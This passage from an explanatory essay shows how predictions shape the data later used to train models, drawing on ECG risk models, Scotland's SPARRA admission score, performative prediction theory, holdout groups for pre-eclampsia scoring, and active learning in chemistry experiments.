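| What the model learned to predict | AUC for stent or bypass, catheterized patients | AUC for 30-day events, untested patients |
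|---|---|---|
| Stent or bypass (ST-MEM model) | 0.770 | 0.478 |
| Stent or bypass (ECGFounder model) | 0.745 | 0.422 |
| Stent or bypass (ECGFlow model) | 0.740 | 0.381 |
| Heart attack from a blocked artery | 0.636 | 0.709 |
| Heart attack with a typical ECG change (STEMI) | 0.638 | 0.693 |
| Heart attack without that change (NSTEMI) | 0.626 | 0.680 |
| Unstable angina | 0.486 | 0.310 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.687 | 0.517 |

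The three models trained on stents and bypasses did well among catheterized patients but worse than guessing among untested ones. The models for heart attacks kept working among untested patients. In that group, 30.5% of patients in the top tenth of blocked-artery scores had a cardiac event, compared with 2.7% in the bottom tenth. The order was reversed for the unstable angina scores, with 5.7% in the top tenth and 34.3% in the bottom tenth. The model for any acute coronary syndrome showed a mix of both patterns, with cardiac events more common at both ends of its scores than in the middle.

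The models could not reliably detect unstable angina from the ECG. Even for new patients from Chongqing, the AUC was 0.618 for unstable angina, compared with 0.908 for STEMI. The study also could not determine which untested patients had a blockage. Cardiac events are an imperfect substitute for testing, because some blockages cause no event within 30 days and some events have other causes.

The result for unstable angina has another possible explanation. In the Chongqing data, heart-attack patients were labeled as not having unstable angina and made up about 23% of that model's negative examples, so the model may have learned to give heart-attack ECGs low scores. Its AUC for predicting cardiac events in catheterized patients was also worse than guessing, at 0.402. The models trained on stents and bypasses are better evidence for the effect of selective testing, because doctors use those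 treatments for heart attacks too. But the comparison changes the outcome as well as the patients, so selective testing may not account for the whole drop.

### Judging decisions not to test

Obermeyer had earlier used cardiac events to check doctors' own choices. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019; final version 2022) analysed 246,265 emergency visits to a leading US hospital. Doctors ordered a stress test or catheterization after 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of the tested patients then got a stent or bypass. The study treated either procedure as a sign that the test had found a blockage. An algorithm estimated each patient's chance of such a result from 16,405 facts available at the start of the visit.

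Over-testing was easier to establish, because the test results exist. About 1% of tested patients in the lowest tenth of predicted risk got treatment, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. Testing cost an average of $89,714 per year of life saved, which would normally count as good value, but 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year, a common limit. For the 20% of tests done on the lowest-risk patients, the figure was about $1.35 million.

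Among high-risk patients, doctors tested only 38% of those whose predicted risk was as high as that of the top fifth of tested patients. This alone does not prove a mistake, because doctors have information the algorithm lacks. If its predictions were correct, testing the untested high-risk patients would have produced 2,738 positive results, ten times as many as doctors had found in the same sample. When the researchers added ECGs for patients who had them, predicted risk fell for every one of the highest-risk untested patients.

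In place of the missing test results, Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and late diagnoses of heart damage among untested patients in the 30 days after the visit. Widely used clinical rules recommend considering a test when the risk of such events reaches 2%. The rate among untested patients was 1.1% overall but 8.3% among those in the top fifth of predicted risk.

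Among high-risk untested patients who did not get even an ECG, 4.3% had a cardiac event. Doctors had probably overlooked many of these patients, rather than recognised the danger and decided they were too frail for treatment, because doctors would give an ECG to almost anyone with a suspected heart problem, including frail patients.

The strongest evidence came from differences between shifts, because some emergency teams tested more than others and patients couldn't choose their team. High-risk patients who arrived on the shifts with the most testing were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to die within a year than those on the shifts with the least, a reduction of about a third. Across all patients, more testing made no detectable difference to mortality. It is much less clear how many more tests the hospital should do. Estimates of the increase range from 16%, if only the highest-risk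 group benefits, to nearly 100%.

In this study, untested patients with higher predicted risk had cardiac events more often, whereas with the ECG models trained on stents and bypasses, they had them less often. One likely reason for the difference is that this study's algorithm used patients' symptoms and medical histories, which influence testing. Its training data also included cardiac events among untested patients.

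### More scans and more recorded disease

More testing can also add diagnoses to the records for disease that would never have harmed anyone. *Nationwide cohort study on the epidemiology and survival outcomes of thyroid cancer* reports that South Korea's rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses was 15 times as high in 2011 as in 1993. The national cancer screening programme did not include the thyroid, but cheap ultrasound scans of it became common. *Role of breast cancer screening in the overdiagnosis of thyroid cancer* describes how women often had one when they went for breast cancer screening.

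*Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* reports that diagnoses rose from 46.6 per 100,000 people in 2006 to 115.0 in 2012, then fell to 63.5 by 2015 amid public concern about *overdiagnosis*, the detection of real disease that would never have caused symptoms. The death rate did not rise and fall with diagnoses. People with high incomes had more scans and more diagnoses, but people with low incomes had more deaths. For lung cancer and stroke, people with high incomes had fewer cases. *A decade of thyroidology* describes how Ahn and colleagues compared Korean regions and found more thyroid cancer diagnoses where more people were screened. Mortality was low and did not change.

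Some of the extra scans may still have been useful. *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, which covers 434,228 patients, found that mortality from the disease was lowest in 2013 and then rose until 2018, possibly because doctors had begun to overlook dangerous tumours. But part of the rise could have come from doctors finding fewer harmless cancers, which raises the death rate among diagnosed patients even if no more people die. According to the review *Beyond Overdiagnosis*, no randomised trial has shown that thyroid screening works. The review also considers obesity and environmental exposure as causes of the worldwide increase in thyroid cancer.

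Smaller differences appear in American insurance records. *Role of PCPs in diagnosing dementia in traditional Medicare and Medicare Advantage* compares two branches of Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. After adjusting for patients' health and background, new dementia diagnoses were 0.26 percentage points less common in the branch run by private insurers. The gap was 0.11 points when comparing patients of the same doctor. *Diagnostic Coding Intensity among a Pneumonia Inpatient Cohort* found that the number of diagnoses US hospitals recorded for pneumonia patients varied by region, and that differences in patients and facilities did not fully explain the variation between hospitals. These gaps may come from recording habits rather than more testing, and neither study shows which rate is right.

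In Korea, recorded disease more than doubled in six years without a matching change in deaths. That increase came before doctors had AI advice on whom to scan, and the American studies did not examine such advice, so this evidence does not show that a model would steer scans in the same way. But a model trained on Korean diagnoses from 2012 would probably have rated wealthy people as high-risk, and scanning more of them would have produced more diagnoses that seemed to confirm its predictions.

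### Follow-up and tests for low-risk patients

Hospitals can look for missed disease by following up the patients they did not test. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had angiography, an invasive X-ray of the blood vessels. The researchers judged the other 74 by whether signs of a clot appeared later.

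De Groot and colleagues warn against treating follow-up and a definitive test as interchangeable. An appendix may show slight inflammation under a microscope that would have healed by itself, whereas follow-up would record the same patient as healthy. De Groot and colleagues also reanalysed a study of whether doctors can rule out an elbow fracture when a patient can fully straighten the arm. Patients who could do so were meant to get a phone call after 7 to 10 days instead of an X-ray, but 181 of them had an X-ray anyway. When the researchers used those 181 to correct the results, the chance that a patient who could straighten the arm had no fracture fell below the 97% that doctors wanted.

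Follow-up also misses some patients. Mullainathan and Obermeyer could count most cardiac events only if the patient returned to the same hospital system, while death records covered patients wherever they went. Death records also include patients who go untested because a doctor trusts a low risk score a second time. But deaths are rare and have many causes, and deaths from slow-growing cancers come too late to correct a model in current use. A hospital also can't simply compare events in tested and untested patients, because treatment after a positive test may prevent the event.

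Testing a random sample of low-risk patients avoids most of these problems. In the example with 10,000 patients, testing 865 randomly chosen unflagged patients would find about ten missed cases. If the test needs only a blood sample, the main objection is cost. But catheterization can cause strokes, kidney failure and damage to arteries. If it seriously harmed one patient in 400, those 865 tests would harm about two people. According to de Groot and colleagues, doctors now consider angiography unethical for patients at low risk of a clot in the lung. Even a harmless scan can lead to unnecessary surgery if it finds a tumour that would never have grown, as happened in Korea.

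A hospital could instead give a random sample of patients a cheap, safe test and offer the invasive one only to those with a worrying result. This would still miss disease that the cheap test can't detect, such as unstable angina with a normal ECG. Comparing shifts when doctors test more with shifts when they test less adds no risk for patients, but it provides no data on patients who wouldn't be tested on any shift.

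## Health risk scores: predictions that change the outcome

Suppose a patient has a 40% risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next year, and a model estimates this correctly. The patient's doctor gives extra care to everyone with a score of 30% or more, which lowers this patient's risk to 20%. Developers later retrain the model on that year's records. Only 20% of patients like this one needed an emergency admission, so the new model gives them a score of 20%. That is below the cut-off, so the extra care stops and their risk returns to 40%.

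Unlike the data on bail and medical tests, these records have no missing outcomes, and every label is correct. But the labels describe patients who got extra care, and the doctor needs to know what would happen to them without it.

The 40% score is a *self-defeating* prediction, because acting on it makes it less likely to come true. Acting on a *self-fulfilling* prediction makes it more likely to come true.

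### Scotland's emergency-admission score

Public Health Scotland calculates a score of this kind every month for almost the whole Scottish population. The score, called SPARRA (Scottish Patients At Risk of Readmission and Admission), estimates each person's risk of an emergency admission in the next 12 months, and general practitioners (GPs) can look it up when they plan care. Version 3 came into use in 2012–13, and its formula stayed the same for about ten years.

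*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes version 4, which the developers built from the records of about 4.8 million residents between 2013 and 2018. GPs could see version 3 scores throughout those years. Suppose a certain illness gave patients high scores, so GPs followed them up more closely and kept some out of hospital. In the training data for version 4, that illness would look less dangerous than it is. If version 4 simply replaced version 3, GPs might withdraw the follow-up from patients who needed it. The developers couldn't measure this effect by looking at patients whose GPs had no score, because the scores were available across Scotland.

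Version 4 does better than version 3 on the usual tests. Of the 50,000 people each version rated at highest risk, about 4,000 more in version 4's group later needed an emergency admission. But those tests also use records from years when GPs could act on version 3's scores, so they measure how well version 4 predicts admissions under those conditions, not how well it would predict them if GPs saw only version 4's scores.

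The developers suggest giving GPs the higher of the two scores. In the opening example, the old model gives 40% and the new one 20%, so the doctor would still see 40% and the care would continue. The combined score is slightly less accurate on the recorded data, and it keeps any overestimate from the old model. If a new drug had halved everyone's risk, the patient would still have a score of 40%.

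The SPARRA developers identified a hazard but did not measure any harm. They did not estimate how many admissions GPs prevented because of version 3. If GPs rarely acted on the score, the bias in version 4 would be small.

### Scores that settle and scores that swing

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, studied what happens when developers keep retraining a score on patients whose doctors used the previous version. For patients with a given set of features, let h(z) be their admission rate when their score is z. With enough data, each new score equals the rate that the old score produced:

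new score = h(old score).

Higher scores bring more care, so h falls as z rises. In the opening example, h is 20% for scores of 30% or more and 40% for lower scores. The score therefore alternates between 40% and 20% as long as retraining continues.

Suppose doctors instead give care in proportion to the score, with full care at 40% and half as much at 20%. Then h(z) = 40% − z/2. Successive scores are 40%, 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5%, and they settle at about 26.7%. Patients with that score get two-thirds of full care, and 26.7% of them need an emergency admission.

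Whether scores settle depends on how strongly care responds to them. Liley and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, exactly one score reproduces itself when the model is retrained. If the response is weak enough, the scores converge. But if a one-point rise from that score lowers the admission rate by a point or more, retraining leads the score to swing permanently between two values, unless it started at the one that reproduces itself. For example, suppose doctors give full care at 30% or more and none at 20% or less, with a gradual increase in between. A score of 26.7% would reproduce itself, but retraining from 40% would never reach it.

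A settled score can still lead to too little care. The patient with a score of 26.7% has an untreated risk of 40% and gets only two-thirds of the care that a score of 40% would bring. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, give a similar example of a person whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. The score might settle at 30%, which would prompt milder treatment than a 50% risk calls for. They also point out that a more accurate first score can make the second one worse, because the first score guides care well and the new records then differ more from what would have happened without that score.

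### The theory of performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) provides a general framework for such cases. In the paper, θ stands for a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, and D(θ) stands for the distribution of features and outcomes that arises when people use the model with those parameters. Ordinary machine learning assumes that this distribution is the same for every model, but performative prediction allows it to differ. Perdomo and colleagues call the function from each model to its distribution the *distribution map*.

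A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on a single case z. The *performative risk* is the model's average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Because θ appears both in the loss and in the distribution, there are two ways to reduce this risk. Developers can fit the predictions more closely to the data, or they can choose a model whose use makes the data easier to predict. This leads to two definitions of a good model:

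- A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower loss on the data that this model produces. Retraining leaves it unchanged.
- A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, with each model judged on the data that it produces itself.

Retraining reaches a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Perdomo and colleagues call a distribution map ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and θ′,

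W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε × ‖θ − θ′‖.

W is the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The condition also depends on two properties of the loss function, where γ is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards as the parameters move away from the best fit, and β is a maximum for how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the data change. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, state that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β, and that each round multiplies the remaining distance to it by at most εβ/γ.

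A treatment cut-off breaks this condition. When the score of the patient in the opening example falls from 30.1% to 29.9%, the patient loses the extra care and their risk doubles. An even smaller drop across the cut-off would cause the same jump in risk, so no value of ε is large enough.

### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin. Each coin has a feature X, which is either +1 or −1. The model's forecast for the chance of heads is 1/2 + θX, and the true chance is

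1/2 + μX + εθX.

Here μ is the coin's own tendency, and ε is how strongly the forecast pushes the outcome toward what it predicts. Suppose μ is 0.2 and ε is 0.1. If the forecast is 50% for every coin, θ is zero and a coin with X = +1 lands heads 70% of the time.

A developer who fits a model to those tosses gets θ = μ = 0.200. Using that model changes the tosses, so retraining gives 0.220, then 0.222, and approaches the stable value μ/(1 − ε). The optimum, μ/(1 − 2ε), is higher. The table shows the outcomes for coins with X = +1 under each model, and the average squared error for all coins.

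| Model | θ | Forecast of heads | Actual rate of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 0.200 | 70.0% | 72.0% | 0.2020 |
| Stable | 0.222 | 72.2% | 72.2% | 0.2006 |
| Optimal | 0.250 | 75.0% | 72.5% | 0.2000 |

The optimal model's forecast is 2.5 percentage points too high, yet the model has the lowest error. A coin is hardest to predict when heads and tails are equally likely. The exaggerated forecast pushes the rate of heads a little further from 50%, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds.

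Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two parts of this trade-off learning and steering. If a developer tested the optimal model on tosses that the stable model had influenced, the optimal model's error would be 0.2014, slightly higher than the stable model's 0.2006. The optimal model's error falls to 0.2000 only once people use it and the tosses change.

The stable model's forecast of 72.2% is exactly right as long as people keep using the model. Under a neutral forecast the rate would be 70%, but no amount of data collected while the model is in use would reveal this. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason. A health service with a stable score has the same problem if it wants to know whether a group of patients still needs extra care, because the score describes their risk with the care they now get.

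Low prediction error can also conflict with good health. Suppose each patient in a group has a 50% risk of death. A model that predicts this risk correctly has an average squared error of 0.25. If treatment lowers the risk to 20%, correct predictions have an error of 0.16. If doctors give up on these patients and 90% die, correct predictions have an error of 0.09. Choosing a model by performative risk alone would favour the last outcome, unless the loss function also counted deaths.

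An optimal model is also harder to find than a stable one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that developers can check for stability with data from the model in use. To show that a model is optimal, they would need to know how people would respond to every alternative, including models that nobody has used. Step-by-step methods are guaranteed to find the optimum only if the performative risk is convex, meaning its graph is bowl-shaped. The basic theory also assumes that people respond to each model as if it were the first, but doctors may remember how earlier scores performed.

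### Stability without weak responses

Many health services can't avoid cut-offs, since a patient either gets a home visit or doesn't. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves a theorem that covers such cases by using more than one model. The theorem applies to *no-regret* methods, which update a model after each round of data. Over many rounds, the average loss of such a method becomes nearly as low as that of the best single model chosen with hindsight. If developers keep every version and pick one at random for each later prediction, the mixture is close to stable, meaning that no single model would do much better on the data the mixture produces.

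One such method retrains the model on all the data collected so far, instead of only the latest round. If each round in the opening example has the same number of patients, the scores are 40%, 30%, 26.7%, 30%, 28%, 30% and 28.6%, and approach 30%. The score no longer swings widely, but care still changes. Patients get extra care when the score is exactly 30% and lose it when the score is slightly lower, so in the long run about half of them go without it.

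The theorem makes no assumption about how people respond to predictions, which is its main advance on earlier results. It assumes that losses are bounded, that the learning method has the no-regret property, and that every round brings new data from the current model's use. For general convex losses, the bound on the gap from stability after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds. That is practical for a website where results arrive within seconds, but for a score that predicts admissions over the next year, each complete set of labels takes a year to collect.

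Farina and Perdomo extend the result to cases in which people respond to the whole history of models. In these cases the data may never settle into a fixed pattern, so the guarantee covers the sequence of models developers have already used. They also caution that a stable solution may be far from optimal, citing constructed examples in which one has the highest possible performative risk.

### Accurate predictions that do harm

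A stable model can also cause the deaths it predicts. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) address this danger in theory in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In an invented example, a cancer hospital treats two groups of 100 patients, and 50 patients in group A and 20 in group B die within a year. A model predicts both rates correctly. Doctors decide that treatment is futile for anyone with a predicted risk above 40%, so they stop treating group A, and 80 of the next 100 patients in that group die.

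The model's AUC rises from 0.66 to 0.80, because deaths are now more concentrated in the group with the higher score. A hospital that checked only this measure would conclude that the model had improved, although 30 more patients had died. Retraining would raise group A's score to 80%. Those patients would remain untreated, so the new model would be performatively stable.

Comparing predicted and actual death rates would reveal a change, since the model predicted 50 deaths in group A and there were 80. But a mismatch can also mean that the care worked, as in the opening example. A perfect match isn't reassuring either, because if predicted and actual rates agree both before and after doctors start using a score, and the patients are otherwise similar, using the score hasn't changed the average risk at any score level. The hospital therefore needs to know whether outcomes improved or worsened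 and whether the score caused the change.

### Simulations and observed failures

Most of the numerical evidence on health scores comes from simulations. The largest, by Akhil Vaid and colleagues in 2023, used data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions in two health systems. The researchers simulated models that predict death or acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, within five days of admission. They varied how well treatment worked and how closely clinicians followed the models.

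According to HealthDay (2023), a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after retraining. Specificity is the share of survivors the model correctly doesn't flag, so a loss means more false alarms. A likely reason is that patients saved by the treatment were recorded as survivors in the new data, even though they had the features of dying patients. This makes the two groups harder to separate.

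One model can also make data less reliable for another. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes two further scenarios. In one, a hospital creates a mortality model after it has begun using a kidney model, and in the other, it introduces both together. If the kidney model helps doctors prevent kidney failure, it also helps prevent some deaths, so the signs that used to precede those deaths become less predictive. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that preserved performance in every scenario. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* concludes that hospitals need to track which patients a model's predictions affected.

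*A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning* (2024) cites two papers by Adam, Chang and colleagues, one from 2020 on feedback loops that degrade medical models and one from 2022 on how updating a model in use can amplify its errors. Errors can grow if the label is a doctor's judgment instead of a fact such as death. Suppose a model wrongly flags 100 healthy patients for an infection, and doctors accept 30 of these false alarms and record the diagnosis. The next model trains on 30 wrong labels that match the old model's predictions, and may flag more patients of the same kind.

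Hospitals have also seen scores fail in practice. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues cite an analysis in which a sepsis score increasingly overestimated patients' risk during the COVID-19 pandemic. ACP Internist reports that one hospital temporarily turned off its sepsis alerts during the first wave. The pandemic could explain both failures, so they aren't evidence that the scores got worse because of their own influence. None of the studies described here documents a retrained score harming patients.

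Developers can deliberately vary a model's predictions to separate the model's influence from outside changes. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes replacing the predictions with a fixed pattern and reversing the pattern at regular intervals. If the mix of new cases keeps changing with the pattern, the predictions are probably the cause. In tests on simulated data, the method raised false alarms in 0% to 20% of runs, and it often missed weak effects when the intervals were short. The researchers tested it only on synthetic and partly synthetic data. Using it in a hospital would mean showing doctors predictions that the developers know are arbitrary, which would be harder to justify than showing none.

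### Holdout groups and their size

A holdout group lets developers retrain a score without the effects of the old one. The health service chooses some patients at random and calculates no score for them, and their doctors treat them as they would have before the score existed. Developers then fit the new model only to data from these patients. In the opening example, 40% of holdout patients would need an emergency admission, so the new score would still be 40%.

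Patients who had a score but no extra care can't replace a holdout group, because doctors decided not to treat them, often for reasons that also affect the outcome.

If the holdout group is too small, the new model will be inaccurate. If it is too large, many patients lose the benefit of the score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues express this as a total cost for N patients, n of them held out:

total cost = k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n).

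Here k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from a model trained on n people. As n grows, k₂(n) falls, quickly at first and then more slowly. The best n minimises the total cost.

They applied the formula to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure. Aspirin reduces the risk of pre-eclampsia but carries a slight risk itself, so doctors prescribe it only to some women. A score called ASPRE helps them decide which women. The example assumes a population of 5 million with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new version of the score every five years, so N is 400,000. It also assumes that the 10% of women at highest assessed risk get aspirin.

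The best holdout size was 10,271 women, or 2.6% of the total (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438), with 8,172 pre-eclampsia cases expected over five years. A second estimation method gave a group of 13,313 women and 8,164 cases. The number of cases therefore changes little near the best size, and Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise choosing a group somewhat too large over one too small. Because the original ASPRE data were not public, they used synthetic data to estimate how accuracy improves with group size.

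A health service with a larger population can hold out a smaller share of it. If a model's squared error is inversely proportional to the number of people held out, the best size for that group grows with the square root of the population. By that rule, a service with 4,000 pregnancies in the same period would need to hold out about 1,000 women, a quarter of the total, which few services would accept.

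Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also compared holdout groups with two alternatives, never updating the score and retraining it on everyone. They prove that, with frequent enough updates, the excess harm from using holdout groups can grow as slowly as N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients, so the excess per patient approaches zero as the population grows. With either alternative, the excess harm grows at least in proportion to N. The proof assumes that untreated risk changes gradually, that more data keep improving the model, and that a score does more harm as its error increases.

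Risk doesn't always change much over time. The SPARRA developers found that a model trained on 2014 data predicted emergency admissions as well in 2017 as in 2015, as long as it used each patient's latest records. If a population changes this slowly, a health service can keep an old model for years and needs a holdout group only to adopt better methods or new kinds of data.

### The cost to patients without a score

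The main objection to holdout groups is that withholding the risk score can lead to worse care. Without ASPRE, doctors would still prescribe aspirin according to general guidelines, but those guidelines identify women at risk less accurately. Some women in the holdout group would therefore develop pre-eclampsia that aspirin might have prevented.

In their example, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues use two estimates of the rate of pre-eclampsia without the score, about 2.2% and 2.35%. With the score, the rate is about 2.0%. For a group of 10,271 women, that means roughly 15 to 30 extra cases over five years without the score. The women harmed do not benefit from the new model, because it comes into use after their pregnancies.

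Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that it is often unethical not to have a holdout group, because without one the whole population eventually gets inaccurate scores. That is a strong argument about the total number of cases, but it leaves open whether a hospital may impose the risk on particular patients and whether it needs their consent. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that if it is unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score, a health service has to use a less accurate model. They consider holdout groups easier to defend for conditions such as tooth decay, where mistakes are less serious and doctors already find most cases.

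The objection is weaker when nobody knows whether the score helps. Liley and colleagues point out that a randomly chosen holdout group then also works as a clinical trial, because it shows whether patients with scores do better than patients without them. If the trial shows a large benefit, holding out the next group becomes harder to justify.

Holdout groups can also fail if doctors learn which patients tend to get high scores. A doctor who has seen many scores may start giving the same extra care to similar patients in the holdout group, whose outcomes would then no longer show what happens without the score. A health service could prevent this by assigning whole clinics to one group or the other. All patients in the clinics without scores would then depend on their doctors' unaided judgment.

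Some alternatives don't require anyone to go without a score. If hospitals recorded all the care that followed each prediction, developers could try to estimate the effect of that care and adjust for it. This is difficult when the care is an extra phone call or closer attention during a visit, which doctors may not write down. A health service could also decide in advance what care each score leads to, so developers would know exactly what the score had changed. Doctors would then lose much of their freedom to judge each case, and in Britain a score that prescribes treatment would fall under the rules for medical devices.

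## Scientific sampling: experiments and measurements chosen with a model

When chemists use a model to choose experiments, the model affects which outcomes they see. But unlike a health score, which can change outcomes, the model's prediction doesn't affect whether a crystal forms. Laboratory work is slow and expensive, so scientists have good reason to use a model to find the experiments they will learn the most from.

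### How active learning works

*Active learning* is a method in which a model chooses which cases people label next. It suits problems with many cases and costly labels. A chemist may have descriptions of a million molecules, for example, but need a laboratory test to learn whether any one of them binds to a certain protein. Dasgupta, in *Two faces of active learning*, describes the usual procedure:

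1. Start with a large pool of unlabelled cases.
2. Pick a few at random and get their labels.
3. Fit a model to the labels so far.
4. Get a label for the case about which the model is least certain, often the one closest to the boundary between its two predictions.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out.

Choosing each experiment based on earlier results can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose a reaction works only above some unknown temperature, and a chemist wants a cut-off that is wrong about no more than one mixture in a million. That takes roughly a million random tests. But if the chemist always tests the mixture in the middle of the remaining temperature range, each result rules out half of that range, and 20 tests are enough.

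That calculation assumes that some cut-off classifies every mixture correctly. When even the best rule misclassifies some cases, the savings are usually smaller. If the best rule misclassifies 2.5% of cases, finding it very precisely this way takes roughly a fortieth as many labels as random testing, ignoring constant factors.

### A region that the model never tests

Active learning can also settle on the wrong answer. *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) explains this problem with an example, and the version below adds temperatures. A chemist has a list of a million possible mixtures and wants to know which form crystals.

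| Temperature | Share of mixtures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 60–100°C | 45% | No crystals |
| 110–115°C | 5% | Crystals |
| 140–150°C | 5% | Crystals in the hotter half only |
| 180–220°C | 45% | Crystals |

The chemist assumes a single cut-off and starts with ten random tests. There is a 35% chance that all ten come from the two large groups. If they do, and the hottest failure is at 95°C and the coolest success is at 185°C, the model puts the cut-off halfway between them, at 140°C.

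The chemist tests a mixture at 140°C and gets no crystals, so the cut-off moves to 162.5°C. The closest mixture to that is at 150°C, and it does form crystals, so the cut-off moves to 145°C. From then on, every test is close to 145°C and matches the model's prediction. The chemist would have to work through nearly all 50,000 mixtures in that group before the procedure reached one at 115°C.

The final model predicts no crystals below 145°C, which is wrong for the whole group at 110–115°C, 5% of mixtures. A cut-off of 105°C would be wrong for only 2.5%. The tests near 145°C are self-confirming data, like the inspectors' findings in North. Starting with a cut-off of 147°C could have avoided the error. The test near it would have produced crystals, the cut-off would have dropped to about 121°C, and the next test would have been at 115°C.

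A procedure that always tests the case a model is most uncertain about will pass over cases where the model is confident and wrong. Researchers call this the *missed cluster effect*. According to *DEUCE* (2025), Schütze and colleagues first recognised it in 2006, in work on sorting texts by subject. Better measures of a model's uncertainty may not prevent it. The review *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation* warns that standard methods can't identify predictions that are unreliable because training examples are missing.

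One solution is to keep every cut-off that fits the results about as well as the best one, and to test any mixture on which these cut-offs disagree. After the first ten tests, every cut-off between 95°C and 185°C is still possible, so a mixture at 112°C would be tested because the cut-offs disagree about it. Dasgupta explains that this method reaches the best rule given enough test results.

Dasgupta and Hsu instead group similar cases into clusters before anyone labels them. The chemist then tests random members of each cluster, splits clusters with mixed results, and runs fewer tests on those whose results nearly all agree. This can waste effort on cases that no rule could separate. Dasgupta and Hsu describe two equally large clusters, one in which 5% of the cases are exceptions and one that is evenly mixed. Their method would take ten times as many samples from the mixed cluster, even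 if splitting it never helped and splitting the other would have separated out all the exceptions.

### Weights for actively chosen data

Active learning also distorts estimates of a model's accuracy. It favours difficult cases, so a model's average error on the labelled cases is usually higher than its average error on the whole pool. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, developed a correction based on inverse-probability weighting. They had to adapt the method because each case leaves the pool once it has a label. If M of the N cases in the pool get labels, the weight of the m-th case is

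v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1),

where q is the chance that the procedure would pick that case at that step. Purely random choice gives every case a weight of 1. Suppose the pool has 1,000 cases and 100 get labels. If the first case was five times as likely to be picked as under random choice, its weight is 0.28. If it was half as likely, its weight is 1.90.

As with the patrol counts, weighting can't correct for cases that have no chance of selection. In the crystal example, all of the model's mistakes are at 110–115°C, a range the procedure never tests, so the weighted estimate of its error rate would be about 0% instead of the true 5%. Farquhar and colleagues suggest occasionally picking a case at random. If one test in every 20 were random, the chemist would need about 280 tests for an even chance of including one from that range.

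Removing the bias doesn't always produce a better model. When Farquhar and colleagues fitted a straight line to curved data, training with the weights reduced the error. When they trained neural networks to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, the weights didn't help or made the results slightly worse. A neural network is flexible enough to fit its training cases more closely than new ones, which makes its training error too low. Choosing difficult cases makes it too high, so the two biases partly cancel out.

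Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend using the weights when testing any model, but when training mainly if the model is too simple to overfit. Of 15 widely cited papers that built on Gal's earlier work on active learning for images, only two mentioned the bias and none corrected it. Data sets are also often still used after the models that selected them have been replaced, and a bias that helped one model may harm the next.

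### Chemists' habits and random experiments

Chemists leave similar gaps when they choose experiments without a model. Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, studied metal oxides whose crystals form around amines, a family of organic molecules. A public database listed 5,010 of these structures, made with 415 amines. The 70 most popular amines appeared in 79% of the structures. Laboratory notebooks showed a similar habit in the choice of reaction conditions. Over three years, three students ran 557 reactions to make vanadium borates, almost all at pH 8, the value in an earlier publication.

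Jia and colleagues tested whether popular amines work better than others. They chose 55 amines that cost about the same, 27 of them popular and 28 rare in the database or absent from it. They ran 548 reactions, about ten per amine, and drew the pH and the amount of amine at random from ranges centred on published values. Of the popular amines, 17 (63%) produced a good crystal at least once, compared with 21 of the others (75%). This difference could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to prefer the popular amines.

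The researchers then trained one set of models on reactions that people had chosen and another on the random reactions, using the same 37 amines for both. They tested the best model from each set on 110 new random reactions with 11 other amines.

| | Trained on human choices | Trained on random reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions in the training data | 467 | 370 |
| Correct predictions | 69% | 79% |
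| AUC | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Share of successful reactions it predicted | 46% | 85% |
| Amines for which it found a working reaction, out of 7 | 5 | 7 |

The two models disagreed about 23 of the reactions. The model trained on human choices predicted that all 23 would fail, and it was wrong about 16. A chemist who followed its predictions would have skipped the reactions that could have corrected it.

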